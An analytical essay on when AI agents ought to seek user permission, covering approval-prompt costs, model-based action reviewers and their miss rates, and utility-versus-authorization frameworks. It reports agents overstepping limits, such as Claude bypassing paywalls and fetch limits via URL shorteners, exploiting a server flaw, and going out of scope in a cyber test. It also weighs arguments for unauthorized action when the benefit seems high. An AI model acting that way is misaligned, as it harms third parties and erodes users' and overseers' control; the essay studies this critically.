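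Suppose that 1% of prompts concern an unwanted action and that users catch 13.6% of those, as in Anthropic's test. Users then stop one unwanted action in about 735 prompts (1 / (0.01 × 0.136)). At ten seconds each, 735 prompts take about two hours. The prompts are worthwhile only if stopping an unwanted action saves the user more than two hours on average, or about $200 for someone whose time is worth $100 an hour.

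The 1% is an assumption. Ten seconds is a reasonable guess, since Yan's participants took about 8 seconds per prompt, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds with a conventional prompt. The result depends heavily on these assumptions.

| Unwanted actions | Share the user catches | Prompts for each one stopped | Time at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.6% | 735 | 2 hours |
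| 1% | 5% (after 50 prompts) | 2,000 | 5.6 hours |
| 1% | 60% (as in Yan's experiment) | 168 | 28 minutes |
| 0.1% | 13.6% | 7,353 | 20 hours |
| 10% | 13.6% | 74 | 12 minutes |

Most unwanted actions waste far less than two hours. If an agent edits the wrong file, the user can usually restore it in a minute. But deleting a company's customer records could waste thousands of hours, so a prompt before that action is worthwhile even if the user catches the mistake only one time in seven.

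An average can hide this difference. Suppose that 99% of unwanted actions take five minutes to repair and 1% take 400 hours. The average loss is about four hours, so prompting before every action passes the test. But nearly all of the benefit comes from preventing the rare disasters. If the software can identify which actions could cause one, it should prompt only for those, which keeps almost all the protection and removes most interruptions. Such actions seem uncommon. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged that 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

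The illustration leaves out some drawbacks and benefits of prompts. Ten seconds covers reading and clicking, but not getting back into other work. If each prompt also took away a minute of concentration, the 735 prompts would take 14 hours. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts, which would be 22 out of 735, while the illustration accounts for only one. Some of the other refusals may be mistakes, but users probably also refuse because they would prefer a different approach, and the calculation omits the value of steering the agent in this way. It also treats permission only as a way to avoid losses and doesn't consider whether some actions should require permission regardless of losses.

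### Letting another model review the action

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon all introduced modes in which a model reviews actions and the user sees only a few of them. This changes both d and c, because a model's review takes almost none of the user's attention and its catch rate does not fall as the session goes on.

In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them inside the project don't need review, since the user can undo the edits. A classifier reviews most other actions, such as running shell commands and fetching web pages. It makes a quick first check that errs toward blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flags. When it blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

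Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It also missed 17% of "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of those cases were included because an employee had refused the action, so a person had already caught what the classifier might miss.

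In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Like Lumière and LookOut, the classifier has to infer what a person wants from limited evidence. Asking the user would resolve the uncertainty if the user read the question.

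When unwanted actions are rare, false alarms can outnumber catches even if the false-alarm rate is low. If 10 out of 10,000 reviewed actions were unwanted, a classifier with these error rates would stop about 8 of them and block about 40 harmless ones. Users would soon resent a prompt that was wrong five times out of six, but when this classifier blocks a harmless action, the agent usually only has to try again.

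Codex combines a reviewer with a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can change only certain files and can't use the network. Trębacz and colleagues describe a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, which they call illustrative because the proportions depend on the setup. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but a separate agent reviewed them instead. It approved 713 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. OpenAI's documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's restrictions stay the same.

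In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90% of invented cases in which the agent was overeager. Much of this design's benefit comes from the sandbox, which can help even without a reviewer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of such mechanisms, cites a figure from Anthropic that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but also points out that a sandbox protects users only if it is configured correctly.

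Kiro's version first applies the user's rules and sends any action they don't cover to a model. In a week of use inside Amazon, the rules handled about 70% of actions. The model reviewed the rest and passed about 2% of those to the user. Around 0.6% of all actions therefore led to a question, compared with 15.8% of tool calls in Kiro's earlier data, though the two samples cover different users.

Anthropic's test also gives a rough idea of how many more unwanted actions people would catch if they reviewed every action the classifier passed. Testers caught 6 of the 1,053 commands that the classifier would have let through. If 1% of actions are unwanted, people would catch one more in about 17,550 prompts, which would take them about 49 hours at ten seconds each. This figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 6 cases, and people might do better on subtle cases, where knowing their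 own intentions would help. But for routine work, it is a strong argument against also showing the user every action.

All these companies tested their own products, and they sell agents that are more useful when they stop less often. Anthropic's other comparison of the two modes is weaker evidence than the planted-command test. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and a model graded the harm. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, auto mode could also have a lower share with serious harm without being safer, if the systems flagged its sessions for more trivial reasons.

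In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. By August it had concluded that few users did this, and it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. The current documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, with a warning that it "does not guarantee safety".

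According to the same documentation, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. The approval data don't support that change. Users approve nearly all permission prompts, so most prompts don't change what the agent does. But the answer to a good clarifying question does change it, and agents already tend to ask too few of these questions.

### Where a prompt is still worth showing

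Users seem to want prompts roughly where the calculation favors them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three of Anthropic's customers, who all liked auto mode but made exceptions. One goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on production systems, and said he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. The other two want to approve anything that goes to other people, such as a message or a review of a colleague's code. Because Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, their exceptions are stronger evidence than their praise.

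Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that it helps to have users write such exceptions in advance. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the agent reaches the action, so it protects users only as well as their answers do. The group approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about and blocked only 40% of excessive actions overall, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action. Yan assigned all the later recruits to this group, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

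The prompt can also give people more information to base their decision on. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the full invoice data into a report and later requests permission to send the auditor the report. The file name looks ordinary and the recipient is correct, so nothing in the prompt suggests a problem. The prompt they designed quotes the user's original restriction and states that the report contains rows from the invoices.

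| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organizing it around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people in each group the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

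Better prompts take longer to read, so they suit only some actions. They make sense before an agent sends financial records outside the company, for example, but would be a nuisance before it runs a test. Compared with the short description, the most informative design took 17 seconds longer and raised the share of unsafe requests that people caught from 45% to 76%. If 1% of requests were unsafe and these rates held, each additional catch would require about an hour and a half of extra reading and lead people to wrongly refuse about 19 more safe requests. They would probably refuse fewer in practice, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious.

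## Calculated benefit and explicit permission

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a laptop and permits it to delete temporary files. The agent finds a large folder of old video recordings, which the permission doesn't cover, and judges that the user almost certainly no longer needs them. People disagree about whether the agent should ever delete the folder without asking.

On one view, an agent should go beyond what the user authorized if the expected benefit is large enough. Doing so surprises people and makes them trust the agent less, but this view treats those effects as harms to subtract from the benefit. It extends Horvitz's rule that software should act unasked only when the expected result is better for the user than doing nothing. On the opposing view, an action must be authorized before its benefits are even considered, and no benefit can make up for a lack of authorization.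 LookOut's designers could mostly avoid this dispute because users could close an unwanted form, but designers of agents that delete files, spend money and write to strangers can't avoid it.

### Overstepping as a cost

Suppose deleting the recordings would save the user 1 hour if they don't need them and destroy 100 hours of work if they do. Let p be the probability that the user doesn't need them. If nobody is available to ask, deletion has a positive expected value when p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 100, so p must exceed 100/101, or about 99.0%. Subtracting 0.2 hours for lost trust raises this threshold only to about 99.2%.

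An agent that is 99.9% sure would therefore delete the folder, for an expected gain of 0.7 hours. A penalty of more than 1 hour would always prevent the deletion, since 1 hour is the most the user could gain. But a large enough benefit can outweigh any penalty, so the same one might not prevent another unauthorized action that the agent expected to save ten hours.

Defenders of this view can reply that people treat each other the same way. A neighbor may break in to turn off a tap when water is pouring out from under a locked door, but not to turn off a radio.

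As with LookOut, an overconfident agent can do serious harm by following the calculation, and the risk grows with the number of options it considers. Suppose an agent stuck on a task thinks of 20 harmful workarounds and has an independent 5% chance of mistaking each one for a good idea. The chance that at least one will look worth trying is 64%. A check for permission doesn't depend on the agent's estimates of benefit.

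That argument for permission is about consequences, so it would weaken if agents became well calibrated. A separate argument, that the user owns the recordings and so has the right to decide whether to delete them, would hold even if the agent made better decisions.

### Authorization as a condition

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, combine a utility formula with a permission requirement. In simplified notation, the utility of an action is

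T + βL − (λ₁I + λ₂Q + λ₃E + λ₄P).

T is the immediate benefit to the task, and L is a long-term benefit that the user endorses. I, Q, E and P are the penalties for interruption, for questions, for mistakes and undoing them, and for lost privacy. β and the λs are weights that put everything in the same unit.

The agent may apply the formula only to actions that pass two tests. First, the action must be permitted under what Tang and colleagues call a ledger, a record of what the agent may act on, for what purpose, in what way and until when. Second, the probability that the action causes a severe loss, meaning one above some level H, must be no more than a small number ε.

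The ledger changes only when the software has verified that someone granted, changed or withdrew permission. After a user accepts 50 suggestions, the agent may infer that they would welcome another, but not that they have authorized anything. This matches Salerno and colleagues' warning about repeated approvals.

The agent then chooses among four modes.

| Mode | What the agent does | Example on the laptop |
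|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing visible, though it can keep observing and step in later | Leaves the recordings alone |
| Ask | Seeks a goal, a preference, information or permission | Asks whether the user still needs them |
| Assist | Offers information, a suggestion or a draft that the user can reject | Lists the largest folders and when the user last opened them |
| Act | Uses tools, commits resources or changes something outside the conversation | Deletes the temporary files |

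An agent that lacks permission to act may still be able to ask for it. Staying silent also has value, because the agent may learn more and help later. Tang and colleagues' paper is a survey and a proposal, so it offers a clear way to state the problem but no evidence that agents built this way serve people better.

### A deletion, an emergency and a third party

The two views usually agree about the recordings if the user is available. Suppose asking takes three minutes, or 0.05 hours, and the user answers correctly. Asking is then better than deleting without asking at every probability, because 0.05 hours is less than the 0.2 hours assigned to lost trust, and asking also prevents mistakes. The views differ when the user is asleep or unreachable, or is likely to approve without reading.

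Even then, the agent can often find a step that the user can undo. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for help deleting old promotional emails. The recommended response is to offer to archive them instead, so that the user can recover any they want. On the laptop, an agent with permission to reorganize files could compress the recordings. The case for requiring permission before an irreversible deletion is strong, since waiting usually does little harm and a mistake can't be corrected.

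Emergencies are harder for the permission view. Suppose an agent may read an elderly man's smartwatch data and send him reminders, but has no permission to contact anyone else. The watch records a hard fall, and he doesn't respond. If there is a 30% chance that he is badly hurt, and calling an ambulance would gain 1,000 units if he is and lose 20 if he isn't, the call has an expected value of 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.7 × 20 = 286 units. Few people would want the agent not to call because he hadn't given it permission in advance.

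He could have authorized the call in advance, for example in case he didn't answer two messages. Tang and colleagues allow for this by separating escalations that a protocol requires from the agent's ordinary choice between helping and staying silent. But nobody can list every possible emergency, and a general exception for emergencies is risky. If one situation in 10,000 is a real emergency and the agent mistakes 1% of the others for one, it will take about 100 unwarranted actions for each justified one. Attackers could also invent emergencies. The 2025 Model Spec warns models about messages claiming that thousands of people will die unless the model complies. Narrow permissions agreed in advance seem the best answer, though some people will come to harm in emergencies that nobody foresaw.

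When an action affects a third party, the user can't give permission on that party's behalf. Suppose an agent needs data from a website that charges $5, and the agent finds a way around the payment page. Going around it would save the user an hour of searching elsewhere and cost the site $5. A calculation that counts only the user's utilities clearly favors going around the page. A calculation that counts everyone's utilities might favor it too, if the user's hour is worth more than $5 and the agent has no way to pay.

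A ledger of the user's permissions wouldn't prevent this either, unless it also recorded what the site allows. Tang and colleagues' formula has no separate term for harm to other people, although the severe-risk test could cover such harm. For actions like this, the agent needs authorization from both the user and whoever controls the data.

### Agents that work around restrictions

Agents have done much the same thing on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude:

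- worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee;
- used URL shortening services, which give a web page a second address, to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages;
- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitted a sensitive form when it should not have.

Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal effects, and examples like these can't establish how often agents behave this way. But the agent looked for another route when it could have stopped and reported that it needed a token or had reached a limit.

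Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network but left the real internet accessible. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. This rate is weak evidence about ordinary work, because the task was to break into computers and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

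Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to the company's own operational security. It also cites motivated reasoning (reasoning skewed toward a conclusion that suits the goal) and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning is a serious problem for the expected-utility view, because the system uses the same reasoning to pursue the task and to estimate whether overstepping is worthwhile.

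The permission view also has a problem if the permission exists only as an instruction to the model. A rule that the model can reason its way around works much like a penalty. Other software has to check each action, but agents may find routes that the check doesn't cover, as the URL shorteners illustrate.

### Whether a firm rule is a hidden calculation

Horvitz pointed out that anyone who sets a fixed threshold implicitly chooses a ratio between harms and benefits. Defenders of expected utility can reply that, by the same reasoning, a rule against unauthorized actions amounts to a penalty larger than any possible benefit, and that it would be more honest to state the number and defend it.

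The reply is partly right. It works well against ε, the limit on the probability of a severe loss. If the limit is one in 1,000, it implies that a severe loss is about as bad as losing 1,000 minutes when the action would save a minute, but 1,000 days when the action would save a day. No single set of utilities fits both, so a fixed limit is too strict for some actions or too lax for others. The limit also applies to each action separately, so an agent that takes 1,000 independent actions, each exactly at the limit, has a 63% chance of causing at least one severe loss.

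The reply works less well against the permission requirement. Someone who would never read a friend's diary behaves as if reading it had an enormous penalty, but that doesn't mean they weighed the penalty against the benefits. Treating the rule as an infinite penalty would also stop an agent from doing anything, because there is always a tiny chance that it has misunderstood its permission. People who respect permission still act once they have checked that they have it.

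Deciding what a permission covers still takes judgment. "Free up some space" could include deleting the recordings or not. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its automated reviewer came from misjudging what a permission covered. Requiring permission therefore replaces an uncertain estimate of benefit with an uncertain interpretation of the user's words. The interpretation is usually easier to check, and the agent can ask when it is in doubt.

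### Fixed levels and separate decisions

Designers can also decide in advance how much the software may do alone. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens describe ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion, and at level 7, the computer acts and then informs the person. Feng and colleagues' *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

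A fixed level is easy to understand, and it largely meets Shneiderman's demand that users be able to predict what software will do. But it works poorly for an agent whose actions vary widely in risk. A user who approves every step may read 99 harmless requests for each one that matters, and a user who only observes may learn of a deletion after it has happened. Deciding action by action avoids these problems, but it makes the agent less predictable, and every decision depends on the agent's estimates.

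Tang and colleagues also doubt that the modes form a single scale of autonomy. A question leaves the user in charge, but answering it may take more effort than correcting a draft. A draft can influence the user's decision, even though the user still makes it.

A reasonable compromise is to set a level of automation for each kind of action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens already allowed a system to have different levels for gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Tang and colleagues suggest separate permissions, based on consequence, for reading, drafting, reversible changes, communication with outsiders and irreversible commitments. The agent can calculate whether to take any action the user has permitted. If it is unsure, it can assist or ask instead of acting, but only the user can extend its permissions. For example, a user might allow all reading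 and reversible changes and require approval for the rest.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec took the permission view. It required the agent and user to share an understanding of which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop for approval. The agent had to stay within this scope even if leaving it seemed to be in the user's best interest, but it should ask for a wider scope if that would give much better results. OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that constant requests would train users to approve everything.

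OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in the new version, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

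Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar overall. The new version tells models not to get around restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly. If a model expects the user might regret a request on reflection, it should raise the matter, but it should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". Tang and colleagues make the same distinction by keeping the agent's beliefs out of the ledger.

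By contrast, users can now explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects, which previously nobody outside OpenAI could override. This makes sense for side effects on users' own files, since users can decide what risks to take with them. It makes less sense for effects on other people, who haven't agreed to the risks, so protecting them depends more on the rules about harm.

OpenAI still allows some weighing. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance on side effects as considerations for models to balance against finishing the task quickly and well. It also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and not one for models to pursue on their own. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users of its always-on agents, called dots, set goals and define what the agents may do alone, and a separate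 check takes place before a dot acts.

Anthropic's post on building trustworthy agents describes a similar structure, in which users can allow an action always, require approval for it or block it. They might let Claude read their calendar freely but require approval for each invitation it sends. Within those permissions, Claude should look up missing facts itself and ask about preferences that only the user can settle. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. The post also quotes Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, which favors "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed". Auto mode, however, discourages clarifying questions.

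These documents describe what the companies intend. The cases on real websites are evidence that training hasn't fully achieved it.

### Whose utilities count

Someone has to choose the weights in a utility formula, and for most products that is the company. LookOut's users could replace its default utilities, but many people never change a default, and an agent today may have no such setting.

The company's interests can differ from the user's. Suppose an unrequested offer of help saves the user 5 minutes if they want it and wastes 2 if they don't. The software should make the offer when the probability that they want it is above 2/7, or 29%. Now suppose the company gains the equivalent of 1 minute from every offer, because people who see offers use the product more. If the calculation includes this gain, the threshold falls to 1/7, or 14%. At a probability of 20%, the software would then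 make the offer, and the user would lose 0.6 minutes on average.

This can happen even if nobody puts profit into the formula, since a team that adjusts a threshold until engagement peaks may get the same result. Tang and colleagues therefore warn against automatically maximizing engagement, trust or acceptance. When software doesn't offer help, it also collects no data on whether help would have left the user better off, so its records favor offers that are easy to accept.

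The direction of the bias depends on how the company earns money. A company that charges by use gains when an agent runs longer, while one that charges a flat fee pays for the extra computing and so gains when the agent does less checking. Both may gain from fewer permission prompts if customers prefer agents that rarely stop. OpenAI says it intends to optimize its models' responses for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on site that doesn't benefit the user. In an example from its 2025 Model Spec, the model should tell someone with little money and simple needs that the free plan may be enough. This commitment is useful, but outsiders would need to see how OpenAI trains its models to know whether the company keeps it. Tang and colleagues suggest that researchers fix the weights before they see the results or report each cost separately, which would at least make the choices visible.

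Even without a profit motive, it may be unclear whose benefit the agent should calculate. If a shop builds an assistant on OpenAI's models, the shop's instructions outrank the customer's. Ferreira distinguishes owning an agent from holding a mandate over it, which is the revocable authority for it to act on someone's behalf. A vendor can run an agent and shut it down even when a customer holds the mandate, but the agent is accountable to the customer for what it does. On this account, the formula should use the customer's utilities, not the vendor's profit.

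Explicit permission gives users some protection, because they can forbid an action without knowing or disputing the company's numbers. But the company also designs the permission screen. If the most prominent button allows everything, many users will press it, and the ledger will record a permission they never really considered.
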